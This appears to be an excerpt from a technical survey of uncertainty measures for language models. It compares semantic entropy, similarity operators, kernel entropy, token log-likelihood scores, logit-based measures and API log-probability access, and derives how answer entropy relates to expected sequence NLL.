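$$\hat P_{\text{sum}}(C_k) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_k} p(s \mid x)}{\sum_{s} p(s \mid x)}, \qquad \hat P_{\text{count}}(C_k) = \frac{|C_k|}{n}.$$

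Suppose a sample contains three wordings of "Paris" with probabilities of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and two wordings of "Lyon" with 0.03 and 0.02. Summing the probabilities for each city gives a 90/10 split and an entropy of 0.47 bits. Counting the responses gives 60/40 and 0.97 bits, because it treats all five wordings as equally probable. In a larger sample, the common wordings would appear many times and the counts would approach the model's distribution.

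The 2023 paper also sums probabilities within groups, but its printed estimator then averages the groups' surprisals with equal weight. For groups with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, this gives 1.74 bits, although the entropy of two categories can be at most 1 bit. The 2024 version weights each group's surprisal by that group's rescaled probability, which gives the correct 0.47 bits.

Farquhar and colleagues also replace each response's log-probability with the mean per token, so that long responses are not given less weight for their length. This can distort the group probabilities. A one-token response with probability 0.30 keeps a weight of 0.30, while a ten-token response with probability 0.03 gets a weight of 0.70. They concede that the step has little theoretical justification.

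McCabe and colleagues found that the two versions give nearly identical distributions over groups on average, but summing was more reliable when a sample happened to contain too many very rare answers.

Either version usually requires about ten responses. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024) estimate that sampling adds five to ten times the computation of an ordinary response. They trained a linear classifier, described in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, to predict from the network's internal activations whether discrete semantic entropy would be high or low. The classifier needs only one response, or none if it reads the activations at the end of the question. It detected wrong answers less well than sampling did.

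### What a sorting error costs

If eight of ten responses name Paris and two name Lyon, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If the sorter splits the Paris responses into two groups of four, it rises to 1.52 bits, although the model's answers have not changed. If the sorter merges Paris with Lyon, it falls to zero. The general relation between a coarse grouping and a finer one is

$$H_{\text{fine}} = H_{\text{coarse}} + \sum_k P(C_k)\, H(\text{subgroups of } C_k).$$

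Here the split adds 0.8 × 1 bit. Splitting a common answer therefore raises the entropy much more than splitting a rare one in the same way. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same two errors for a confidence score, which falls when one answer is split and rises when different answers are merged.

Audits of NLI sorters have found both responses that were wrongly separated and responses that were wrongly merged. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026) checked the groups for 100 search questions with ten responses each and found them 94% accurate. Most of the errors were wordy refusals that the NLI model had put in separate groups, so a model that consistently declined to answer could appear highly uncertain. *Anchor and Check* (2026) examined 200 pairs of short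 answers that an NLI model had merged and found that 8% of the merges were clearly wrong.

A general-purpose language model can also do the sorting. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), an overview of uncertainty measures, describes this approach as more flexible than using an NLI model. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) gives the sorting model all the responses in one prompt and asks for a group number for each. The prompt includes an instruction to ignore hedging, so "I guess Paris is the capital of France" goes in the same group as "Paris is the capital city of France". This keeps differences in wording from affecting the entropy, but it also discards any doubt that the answering model expressed in words.

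### Separating the comparison from the formula

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) divides each of these methods into two parts. A comparison operator scores how close two responses are to giving the same answer, and the scores for all pairs form a matrix $S$. An aggregator $F$ turns the matrix into a single uncertainty score, $U = F(S)$. In semantic entropy, the NLI model is the operator, and the grouping and the entropy formula make up the aggregator. Hoche and colleagues argue that researchers have mostly designed new aggregators and borrowed operators built for other purposes.

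They tested three existing operators on pairs whose correct treatment was known. The NLI model scores entailment. A sentence encoder turns each text into a vector and compares the vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. The third operator does the same with the language model's own internal activations. The table gives mean similarities, along with those from an encoder that Hoche and colleagues trained for the task:

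| Pairs | Same answer? | Existing operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest and longest correct responses to a question | Yes | 0.29 (NLI) | 0.80 |
| Correct sentence and bare reference answer | Yes | 0.27 (NLI) | 0.57 |
| Correct response and a copy with the key fact changed | No | 0.91 (sentence encoder) | 0.45 |
| Correct and wrong responses with the same last four words | No | 0.87 (activations) | 0.35 |

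In one pair from the first row, the short response is "Charles Darwin" and the long one adds that he published *The Origin of Species* in 1859. The short response does not entail the date, so the NLI model's output is correct. The error comes from requiring entailment in both directions when the question asked only for the author.

Farquhar and colleagues had already relaxed this rule for the biographies, where two answers match if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This keeps the Darwin responses together but makes the groups depend more on the order in which answers are compared. If "in 1998" starts a group, both "1 October 1998" and "5 May 1998" join it, even though they contradict each other.

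To train their encoder, Hoche and colleagues sampled ten responses from Llama-3.1-8B to each of 3,160 search questions, and a larger model marked each response as correct or incorrect. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two correct responses and one incorrect response. From these they formed triplets: a correct response $a$, another correct response $p$ and an incorrect response $n$. The encoder reads the question with each response and produces a vector of length one. Training reduces the loss

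$$L = \max\big(0,\; a \cdot n - a \cdot p + 0.2\big),$$

which is zero once the two correct responses are more similar to each other than $a$ is to the wrong one by at least 0.2. The wrong response answers the same question, often in similar words, so the encoder has to learn which words carry the answer. When Hoche and colleagues took the wrong responses from other questions instead, mean AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.705.

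They then used the encoder in existing methods and tested these on six models and six datasets, half of them with questions about images. The encoder raised AUROC in 120 of 126 comparisons (seven methods on 18 combinations of model and dataset), and the best mean AUROC rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Comparing 20 responses took about 0.03 seconds per question instead of 1.2, because the encoder processes each response once, while an NLI model processes every pair.

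One of the seven methods was mean token entropy, in which the encoder weights each token. It improved on average but got worse for all three text models on HotpotQA, and these were three of the six failures.

The training data are based on the assumption that all correct responses to a question mean the same thing. If a question had several correct answers, such as a request to name a prime number, the encoder would learn to treat "seven" and "eleven" as equivalent. The training data also never include two wrong responses as a matching pair. An encoder that grouped correct responses and scattered wrong ones would raise AUROC without sorting by meaning any better. Hoche and colleagues reply that the encoder learns to recognise equivalence rather than truth. They show that it gives two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France a similarity of 0.98, about the same as for two sentences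 naming Paris. One such pair is weak evidence, and hand-labelled groups of wrong answers would be a better test.

### Graded similarity instead of groups

Sorting responses into separate groups treats any two as either the same or different. *Kernel Language Entropy* (Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) points out that semantic entropy therefore separates "apple" from "granny smith" as completely as it separates "apple" from "house". The paper's own measure uses degrees of similarity, so related answers contribute less uncertainty than unrelated ones.

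Kernel language entropy starts from a network that connects the responses. Each ordered pair adds 1 to the strength of a connection if the NLI model outputs entailment, 0.5 for neutral and 0 for contradiction. A heat kernel, which describes how heat would spread along the connections, turns the network into a similarity matrix $K$. After rescaling so that the diagonal sums to one, the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ of $K$ are non-negative and also sum to one. The uncertainty is their Shannon entropy, known in physics as von Neumann entropy:

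$$H(K) = -\sum_i \lambda_i \log_2 \lambda_i.$$

For two responses with similarity $s$ in the matrix, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. The entropy is 1 bit if $s = 0$, 0.81 bits if $s = 0.5$ and zero if $s = 1$. Nikitin and colleagues prove that, for any grouping, the formula can reproduce semantic entropy exactly if similarity is constant within each group and zero between groups.

A graded measure also depends on the operator. The sentence encoder gave contradictory responses a mean score of 0.91. At that score, two equally likely contradictory responses would have an entropy of 0.26 bits, when they should count as different answers and have an entropy of 1 bit.

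Nguyen, Payani and Mirzasoleiman (2025) give another reason to avoid hard groups in *Beyond Semantic Entropy*. For Llama-3.1-8B on SQuAD, questions with longer responses produced more groups, with a rank correlation of 0.83. When each of ten responses forms its own group, discrete semantic entropy is always 3.32 bits, whether the responses are near-paraphrases or unrelated. Their alternative is

$$U = -\frac{\log m_1 + \dots + \log m_n}{n}, \qquad m_i = e^{f(a_i, a_1)/\tau} + \dots + e^{f(a_i, a_n)/\tau},$$

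where $f$ is the similarity of two responses and $\tau$ sets how strongly the closest matches dominate the sum $m_i$ for response $i$. The score falls when responses have close neighbours. It outperformed semantic entropy on question answering, summarisation and translation. Unlike an entropy over answers, however, its value depends on the scale of $f$ and on $\tau$, so it does not measure the spread of answers in bits.

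### How fine should the categories be?

Even a perfect sorter needs a rule for how much detail makes two answers different. Farquhar and colleagues describe a case in which a model gave the launch of a British television service as 1998 in one response and 1 October 1998 in two others. Entropy is 0.92 bits if the year and the full date are separate categories, and zero if they share one. For someone who wanted only the year, the higher figure would overstate the model's uncertainty, because all three responses agree on the year.

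*Calibrated?* (2026), a study of medical question answering, calls the grouping of open answers "inherently underdetermined" because several valid groupings can exist at different levels of abstraction. For example, it instructs the sorter to join answers that recommend the same drug or drug class, and to separate answers that recommend different drugs or drug classes. Both instructions apply when one answer recommends atorvastatin and another recommends rosuvastatin, which are different drugs in the same class.

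Suppose ten responses recommend a drug: four name atorvastatin, four name rosuvastatin, and two name lisinopril, which is not a statin like the other two. The entropy is 1.52 bits by drug and 0.72 bits by class. The Paris example gave the same figures, but here neither grouping is a mistake. A pharmacist filling a prescription needs to know the specific drug, while the class may be enough for a student learning which type of drug to use. Entropies are comparable across models or questions only if the categories are equally specific.

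With an encoder, the similarity threshold controls how fine the groups are. Hoche and colleagues put two responses in the same group if their similarity exceeded 0.5. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.7 increased the mean AUROC of discrete semantic entropy from 0.656 to 0.751, with the same responses and entropy formula.

### Does the sorter or the formula limit performance?

Hoche and colleagues call the comparison operator the primary bottleneck. Their results make it possible to change the operator and the formula separately. These are mean AUROCs over the 18 combinations of model and dataset:

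| Formula | Original operator | Trained encoder |
|---|---|---|
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.612 (NLI) | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy with summed probabilities | 0.610 (NLI) | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy, heat kernel | 0.677 (NLI) | 0.756 |
| Entropy of the eigenvalues of a cosine matrix | 0.679 (sentence encoder) | 0.759 |

Replacing the NLI model with the trained encoder as the operator in semantic entropy adds about 0.12. Keeping the NLI model and changing the formula to kernel language entropy adds about 0.07, which is smaller but not negligible. With the trained encoder, the gap between the two formulas shrinks to 0.03. A threshold of 0.7 would close most of that gap by raising the score of discrete semantic entropy to 0.751, but this threshold looks best partly because it was identified on the same test data. On these data, the operator matters more than the formula, and the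 choice of formula matters less when the operator is good.

In other studies, the formula also mattered when the operator stayed the same. Nikitin and colleagues used one NLI model throughout, and kernel language entropy with the heat kernel had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy in 72% of 60 scenarios. Part of this gain comes from using more of the NLI model's output, since semantic entropy ignores the difference between neutral and contradiction. Kuhn and colleagues computed two scores from the same groups, so that explanation does not apply to their comparison. On CoQA, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.77, while the number of groups had an AUROC of 0.66. McCabe and colleagues found the opposite ranking with newer models. Their estimates of the total number of groups, including unseen ones, detected wrong answers better than the entropy estimates did.

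The effect of the sorting method also depends on the length of the responses. Hoche and colleagues set no length limit, and with the NLI model, semantic entropy on TriviaQA had a mean AUROC of only 0.577. For one model it was 0.458, which is worse than chance. Kuhn and colleagues had reached 0.83 on the same dataset with short answers and a similar NLI model. Much of the new encoder's gain therefore comes from replacing a sorter that failed on long responses, and the comparison does not include a general-purpose language model such as GPT-3.5, which Farquhar and colleagues preferred for sorting. For short answers, plain text matching can be good enough. When *Anchor and Check* replaced it with a small NLI model on two sets of short questions, the AUROC of every agreement-based method fell by 1.1 to 2.6 percentage points.

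## How is uncertainty computed from token log-likelihoods?

A token-level measure requires only one response and the token probabilities at each position in it. Suppose a model answers a question about Australia's capital with "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and each word is one token. For each token, the table lists its probability, the probabilities of the other candidates at that position, and the surprisal and token entropy in bits.

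| Token | Probability | Other candidates | Surprisal | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.50 | 0.25, 0.125, 0.125 | 1.00 | 1.75 |
| capital | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| of | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
| Australia | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| is | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.14 |
| Canberra | 0.60 | 0.40 (Sydney) | 0.74 | 0.97 |

For a response of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_t$ and token entropies $H_t$, the usual formulas are

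$$\text{sequence NLL} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_t, \qquad \text{mean NLL} = \frac{\text{sequence NLL}}{T},$$

$$\text{perplexity} = 2^{\text{mean NLL}}, \qquad \text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t.$$

Here the sequence NLL is 2.27 bits, the mean NLL is 0.38 bits, and the mean token entropy is 0.70 bits. The perplexity is 1.30, as if the model had chosen among 1.3 equally likely tokens at each step. Perplexity ranks responses in the same order as mean NLL.

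Some researchers use only the probability of the least likely token. In this response, that token is "The", which has a probability of 0.50 and is unrelated to the choice of city. The answer-span NLL covers only the tokens that state the answer, so here it is the NLL of "Canberra", 0.74 bits.

Now suppose the same model, asked who wrote *Middlemarch*, responds "George Eliot". It gave "George" a probability of 0.55 and "Mary" 0.45, and after "George" it gave "Eliot" 0.98. The measures disagree about which response is more certain:

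| Measure | Canberra response | "George Eliot" | More certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence NLL (bits) | 2.27 | 0.89 | George Eliot |
| Mean NLL (bits) | 0.38 | 0.45 | Canberra |
| Least likely token | 0.50 | 0.55 | George Eliot |
| Mean token entropy (bits) | 0.70 | 0.57 | George Eliot |
| Answer-span NLL (bits) | 0.74 | 0.89 | Canberra |

If "Mary" was the start of "Mary Ann Evans", George Eliot's real name, the model put all its probability on one author and its answer entropy was zero. Answer-span NLL still ranks this response as the less certain one, because it counts probability split between two names for one person the same way as probability split between two cities.

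### Surprisal and entropy at one position

At a single position, surprisal and token entropy can differ widely. If the program had drawn the 2% candidate, say "Austria", after "The capital of", the surprisal would have been 5.64 bits, while the entropy would have stayed at 0.14 bits. Entropy can also exceed surprisal. If the top token has probability 0.5 and 1,024 others share the rest equally, drawing the top token gives a surprisal of only 1 bit, but the entropy is 6 bits.

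A high surprisal therefore means the sampled token was unlikely, and a high entropy means many continuations were possible at that position. Ahmed, Ong and DeLuca (2026) add varentropy, the variance of surprisal across the candidates at one position, in *LogitScope*, a tool for inspecting these quantities. They interpret high entropy with high varentropy as a sign that the model is divided between distinct options. The formula doesn't quite support this, because two equally likely tokens have the same surprisal and so a varentropy of zero. Varentropy is high when one token dominates and many unlikely ones share the rest, as in the example with 1,024 others, where it is 25 squared bits.

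### The length problem

Every token adds to the sequence NLL, so longer responses tend to get higher uncertainty scores. The standard remedy is to divide by the number of tokens, but this tends to overcorrect. *UNCERTAINTY-LINE* (Vashurin, Goloburda et al., 2025) measured the uncertainty of Llama 3.1 8B on translation, news summaries and grade-school mathematics, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. Sequence NLL rose with length in the plotted results for German–English translation, news summaries and mathematics, while perplexity and mean token entropy fell. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so for translation both trends are errors in the measures.

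Their correction fits a straight line that predicts the uncertainty score $u$ from the length $|y|$ of the response, and keeps only the difference:

$$u_{\text{corrected}} = u - (\alpha |y| + \beta).$$

If the line predicts 21 bits for a 50-token translation and the translation has an NLL of 30 bits, its corrected score is 9 bits. Fitting the line requires no labelled data. But in mathematics, longer solutions were wrong more often, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks, Vashurin and colleagues fit a second line, from length to quality, and add back the part of the trend that reflects quality. Fitting the second line requires correct answers to train on.

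*TokUR* (2025) gives further evidence that length can be informative. On three sets of mathematics problems, dividing the log-likelihood by length consistently lowered the AUROC for detecting wrong solutions, and length alone was a competitive score. Normalising by length hardly matters for short answers. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) compared raw and normalised versions of its measure on five sets of questions about images, and the AUROCs differed by at most 0.01. It recommends raw probabilities for short answers and normalised ones for long answers.

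A length bias can also make an uncertainty measure look better than it is, if the method of marking correctness shares that bias. Researchers often label a response as correct if it shares enough words with a reference answer, and ROUGE-L, a common score of this kind, favours short responses. Sequence probability also favours short responses, so it looks better under such scores. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, tested eight uncertainty methods on four models and four datasets with seven ways of marking correctness. Under word-overlap and similar scores, counting tokens or characters was competitive with real uncertainty measures. Those counts came last when another language model judged the answers, which was the marking method that agreed best with human annotators.

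Averaging also dilutes the token that determines the answer. In the earlier example of a 20-token response, the even choice between two cities added only 0.05 bits to the mean. *Confidence-Based Response Abstinence* (2025) notes that a single unusual word can also lower the whole score. A harmless word with probability 0.001 adds 0.5 bits to the mean of those 20 tokens, ten times as much as the choice of city, because the average depends on how improbable each token is, regardless of whether it matters to the answer.

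Using only the least likely token avoids this dilution, but the measure again depends on length because a longer response has more chances to include an unlikely token. If each token independently has a 1% chance of falling below some probability threshold, at least one token does so in 18% of 20-token responses and 87% of 200-token responses.

The normalised probability, $p(y \mid x)^{1/T}$, is the reciprocal of perplexity. For the Canberra response it is 0.77, while the response's actual probability is 0.21. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) points out that normalised probabilities do not sum to one over all responses. They can serve as scores, but putting them into an entropy formula does not give the entropy of the model's responses.

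### Weighting tokens by relevance

Several methods keep the average but give more weight to the tokens that carry the answer. The best known is TokenSAR, by Duan and colleagues:

$$U = \sum_{t=1}^{T} w_t\,(-\log_2 p_t), \qquad w_t = \frac{R_t}{R_1 + \dots + R_T}.$$

A second model judges the relevance $R_t$ of token $t$ by how much deleting the token changes the meaning of the question and response together. Suppose this gives "Canberra" a weight of 0.8 and the other five words 0.04 each. The score then rises from the plain mean of 0.38 bits to 0.65, close to the 0.74 bits of "Canberra" alone.

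Rare technical terms often span several tokens, and deleting only part of a word reveals little about the word's relevance. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Word-Sequence Entropy*, therefore delete whole words and give every token in a word the same relevance. They sampled five responses from Llama 2 7B to each question in a set of medical exam questions. Only a small share of the words carried the main meaning, and irrelevant words contributed much of the total surprisal.

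Other methods weight tokens without deleting any. Hoche and colleagues use an encoder that represents a response as a sum of one vector per token, and they weight each token's entropy, rather than its surprisal, by the length of its vector. Training the encoder to separate right answers from wrong ones lengthens the vectors of words that state the fact. *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision* (2026) weights each token's uncertainty by how much attention the token receives from later tokens, then averages only the highest of these weighted uncertainties. In code, a token may have a low probability only because there were several valid ways to write the line, or because the correct token is rare.

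*Probability is Not Enough* (2026) raises a doubt about some of these gains. It examines a method that selects important tokens by attention and multiplies their probabilities. Ten tokens with probability 0.9 have a product of 0.35, and 20 have a product of 0.12, so the score also depends on how many tokens the method selects. An improvement could therefore come from the number of tokens rather than their probabilities. Weights that sum to one, as in TokenSAR, avoid this particular problem.

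Certainty also varies with the type of token. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) found it higher for digits, symbols and punctuation than for words. Weighting the tokens cannot help with "George Eliot", where the important token has a low probability only because part of the probability goes to another correct name.

### Scores from raw logits

Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, start from that kind of competition between answers. When they asked Llama 2 to name a US president, the most probable name had a probability of only 0.377, because the model had learned the names of many presidents. On a question about the future of the universe, it gave its answer a high probability because it had learned only one hypothesis. Training causes this because each example with one correct answer lowers the probability of the other answers.

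Their remedy uses logits, the raw scores $z$ that the softmax turns into probabilities. Two candidates with logits of 20 and 18 have probabilities of 0.88 and 0.12, and so do two candidates with logits of 30 and 28. Ma, Chen and colleagues argue that higher logits mean the model has seen more evidence in training, and that normalising discards this information. From the $K$ largest logits they compute

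$$EU = \frac{K}{(z_1 + 1) + \dots + (z_K + 1)},$$

where $EU$ stands for epistemic uncertainty, the part due to missing knowledge. It is 0.050 for the lower pair and 0.033 for the higher pair. They multiply it by a measure of spread among the same tokens, then use the least reliable tokens to score the response. A token with many good alternatives can then count as reliable.

The argument has a gap, because the training loss does not fix the overall level of the logits. With natural logarithms, a token's logit is $z = \log p + \log Z$, where $p$ is the token's probability and $Z$ is the sum of $e^{z}$ over the vocabulary, so $\log Z$ is the only information the logit adds to the token's surprisal. Adding 10 to every logit raises $\log Z$ by 10 without changing any probability or the training loss. Ma, Chen and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that training still restrains the scale of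 the logits, because the loss can be split into two terms, one of which penalises large logits. But the two terms still add up to the original loss, whose gradients with respect to the logits sum to zero, so the loss does not directly push their overall level up or down. Training may still affect that level through the weights that all tokens share, but only experiments can show whether it does.

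On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the logit score had AUROCs of 0.70 to 0.80 across six Llama models, 0.02 to 0.08 higher than token entropy. The logit level may not explain all of this gain, because the score also measures spread differently. It uses each logit's share of the logits' sum, so logits of 20 and 18 count as a 53/47 split, although the model samples those tokens 88/12.

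Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Energy*, combine logits with the grouping step of semantic entropy. With $n$ sampled responses in all, a group $C$ has the score

$$U(C) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i \in C} \bar z_i,$$

where $\bar z_i$ is the mean logit of the tokens in response $i$. Lower is more certain. With a mean logit of 20, a group containing all five responses scores −20 and a group of three scores −12, so the score reflects both agreement and logits. On Chinese and English factual questions, it raised the AUROC of two models by 0.03 to 0.06 over semantic entropy.

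The gain was larger on questions where all responses had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is always zero on these questions, so its AUROC is 0.5, while the logit score reached 0.59 to 0.67. The token scores therefore contain information that agreement between responses does not capture. However, Ma, Pan and colleagues compare their score only with semantic entropy, and mean NLL also varies among these questions, so the result does not show that logits are better than probabilities.

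### Which services return log-probabilities?

Only those who run a model themselves can access its logits, and access to log-probabilities has narrowed. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) states that GPT-6 Astra, released in September, supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* states that developers must remove log-probability settings from any request in which a GPT-6 model reasons before it answers. Developers can turn reasoning off in GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol.

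Google has also stopped returning log-probabilities from its newest models. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reported that they worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, and a reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that the 3.X models no longer return them. For open-weight models, the documentation of LangChain, a library for building applications, lists a log-probability setting for the hosting services Fireworks and Together. Anyone who runs such a model locally can read the full distribution.

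Token-level measures take less compute than sampling several responses, but they require token log-likelihoods. With a model like GPT-6 Astra, which doesn't provide them, the only way to measure uncertainty from the output distribution is to sample several responses at the temperature OpenAI has set.

A supported setting can also fail without warning. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user tested four models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 and found that a request with only the setting for alternative tokens succeeded but returned no log-probabilities. The models needed a second setting as well. Another user, in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, got an empty list whenever the request required a fixed output format, as classification requests often do.

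The services that return alternatives usually return at most 20 per position. This is enough for NLL, which needs only the probability of the chosen token. LangChain warns that the chosen token may not be the top candidate, so a program that sums the log-probability of the top candidate at each position may score a text that the model did not write. For token entropy, the missing tokens can matter a great deal. If the top 20 tokens cover 90% of the probability, the rest add at least 0.33 bits to the entropy, and up to 2.09 bits if the remaining probability is spread evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000.

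### What the log-probabilities refer to

The measured uncertainty depends on whether a program reads the token probabilities before or after applying the sampling settings. Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.30, 0.08 and 0.02. Top-p filtering at 0.9 keeps the most probable tokens until their probabilities total at least 0.9, then rescales them to 0.67 and 0.33. The entropy falls from 1.37 to 0.92 bits. With greedy decoding, the chosen token has probability 1 after processing, so every response has an NLL of zero.

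Log-probabilities computed before sampling settings such as temperature are applied describe the model, while those computed afterward describe the system that the user samples from. Either can be appropriate, but the choice should match the answer entropy used for comparison. OpenAI says only that its option returns the log-probabilities of the output tokens, without specifying which kind. If sending the same prompt at two temperatures changes the values for the first token, the service computes them after applying the temperature.

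The prompt format also matters, because chat models learn from conversations in which special markers separate the user's turn from the model's. The same question without these markers can give different probabilities. *Look Before You Leap* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2023), an early comparison of twelve uncertainty measures, reports that this format could affect the accuracy of the estimates. Markers can also be included in the average by mistake. Adding five markers with probabilities near 1 to the six tokens of the Canberra response would lower its mean NLL from 0.38 to 0.21 bits.

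Teacher forcing computes token log-likelihoods for a finished text, such as the full text of an answer option, which need not come from the model. *LUMOS* (2026) uses it to measure how strongly a model favours the reference answer, regardless of what the model would have answered. The resulting NLL applies only to the supplied text and may differ greatly from the NLL of the model's own response.

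Surprisal equals entropy on average in sampled text, provided both are computed from the distribution that the program sampled. In greedy text, surprisal never exceeds entropy at any position, because the most probable token has the smallest surprisal and entropy is the average surprisal of all possible tokens, weighted by their probabilities. The NLL of a greedy response, a common uncertainty score, is therefore systematically lower than that of a sampled one.

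When a model scores text it didn't generate, the mean surprisal need not be close to the mean entropy. Ahmed and colleagues ran the preamble of the US Declaration of Independence through a model with 135 million parameters and found a mean token entropy of 1.70 and a perplexity of 11.75. Their formulas use natural logarithms, so that perplexity corresponds to a mean surprisal of 2.46 nats, well above the entropy. The preamble was therefore less predictable for the model than text sampled from the model itself would have been.

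## What is the mathematical relation between the two measures?

The average sequence NLL of a model's own samples equals the answer entropy plus the entropy of the wording within each answer, which measures how much the model varies its phrasing of the same answer. Answer entropy therefore never exceeds the average sequence NLL. The equality is exact for every model and prompt, provided the NLLs and the samples come from the same distribution.

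### From sequence NLL to the entropy of responses

Suppose a program samples many responses to one prompt and averages their sequence NLLs. A response $y$ appears with probability $p(y)$ (leaving the prompt out of the notation) and has an NLL of $-\log_2 p(y)$. The expected NLL is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{sequence NLL}] = \sum_y p(y)\,\big(-\log_2 p(y)\big) = H(Y),$$

which is Shannon's formula applied to whole responses. In the Scotland example, the NLLs of 1, 2 and 2 bits have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected NLL is 1.5 bits, the same as the entropy over the three responses.

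An average of sampled NLLs is thus an unbiased estimate of $H(Y)$, unlike the entropy of observed shares, which is too low on average. Estimates from small samples can still be far off. Suppose one response has probability 0.99 and about a million others ($2^{20}$) share the remaining 0.01 equally. The entropy is 0.28 bits, nearly all of it from the rare responses, each of which has an NLL of 26.6 bits. About 90% of ten-response samples contain no rare response and give an estimate of 0.01 bits. The rest give 2.7 bits or more. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, warn that such averages systematically underestimate entropy because they miss the long tail. A typical sample does give too low an estimate, but the errors cancel out over many samples.

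### Separating the answer from its wording

Let $a$ be the answer category of response $y$. To produce $y$, the model has to give the answer $a$ and phrase it in that particular way, so $p(y) = p(a)\,p(y \mid a)$. Taking negative logarithms gives

$$-\log_2 p(y) = -\log_2 p(a) - \log_2 p(y \mid a).$$

The sequence NLL of any single response is therefore the surprisal of its answer plus the surprisal of its wording given that answer. "It is Edinburgh" has a sequence NLL of 2 bits. The answer has probability 3/4 and contributes 0.42 bits. The wording occurs in one in three of the model's Edinburgh responses and contributes the other 1.58 bits.

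Averaging over all responses turns each surprisal into an entropy:

$$\underbrace{H(Y)}_{\text{expected sequence NLL}} = \underbrace{H(A)}_{\text{answer entropy}} + \underbrace{H(Y \mid A)}_{\text{entropy of wording}}.$$

The last term is the entropy of the wordings within each answer, averaged over the answers in proportion to their probability. For Scotland, the answer entropy is 0.81 bits and the wording contributes 0.69, which add up to 1.5. The wording term cannot be negative, so

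$$H(A) \le \mathbb{E}[\text{sequence NLL}].$$

The two sides are equal only if the model words each answer it gives in just one way, as when it responds to a multiple-choice question with only a letter. *A Mathematical Theory of Semantic Communication* (2024) states the same inequality as a lemma about meanings and the expressions that convey them.

The derivation works for any property that the response fully determines, not only its answer. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses it to split the entropy of a text into the entropy of its length and the entropy of its content given the length. The total entropy is the same for every such split, so a finer answer mapping only moves entropy from the wording term to the answer term.

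The answer entropy cannot be calculated from the NLLs alone. Kuhn and colleagues compare their example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "London" with a case in which the second response is "Rome". The three NLLs are the same in both cases, so any formula that uses only the NLLs must give both cases the same score, but the answer entropy rises from 0.47 bits in the first case to 1.36 bits in the second.

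The inequality holds on average but can fail for a single response. If a model always answers in one word, "yes" nine times in ten and "no" otherwise, its answer entropy is 0.47 bits, but a "yes" has an NLL of only 0.15 bits.

### Two questions in the wrong order

Expected NLL can rank questions in the opposite order from answer entropy because the wording term differs between questions. Suppose that for question 1, a model gives one answer 60% of the time and another 40% of the time, with four equally likely wordings for each. For question 2, it always gives the same answer, in eight equally likely wordings.

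| | Question 1 | Question 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer entropy (bits) | 0.97 | 0 |
| Entropy of wording (bits) | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| Expected sequence NLL (bits) | 2.97 | 3.00 |
| Tokens per response | 2 | 6 |
| Expected mean NLL (bits per token) | 1.49 | 0.50 |

Sequence NLL ranks question 2 as slightly more uncertain, although the model always gives the same answer to it. Dividing by length gives the correct order, but only because of the lengths chosen in this example. If the responses to question 1 had six tokens and those to question 2 had two, the mean NLLs would be 0.50 and 1.50, and the order would be wrong by a much wider margin than with sequence NLL.

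If the wording entropy were 2 bits for every question, the expected NLL would be the answer entropy plus 2 bits, and the two measures would rank the questions identically. The agreement weakens when the wording entropy varies from question to question. The measures should therefore agree closely on a test made up of one-word answers, but not on one that mixes short facts with requests for an explanation. The NLL of a single sampled answer is also a noisy estimate of the expected NLL, which weakens the agreement further.

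### What a probable response guarantees

If a single response has a high probability, most of the model's probability is on one answer, which limits the answer entropy. Suppose there are $K$ answer categories and one response has probability $p$, with $p$ at least $1/K$. The total probability of that response's answer, $q$, is at least $p$, because it also includes the probability of any other wordings of the same answer.

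Now divide the answers into this one and the $K - 1$ others. The answer entropy is the entropy of that two-way split, $h(q)$, plus the entropy among the other answers, which matters only in the remaining $1 - q$ of cases. The entropy among $K - 1$ answers is at most $\log_2(K-1)$, so

$$H(A) \le h(q) + (1 - q)\log_2(K - 1).$$

The right-hand side is largest at $q = 1/K$, where all answers are equally likely, and falls steadily as $q$ rises from there to 1. Since $q \ge p \ge 1/K$, replacing $q$ with the smaller $p$ can only raise it:

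$$H(A) \le h(p) + (1 - p)\log_2(K - 1).$$

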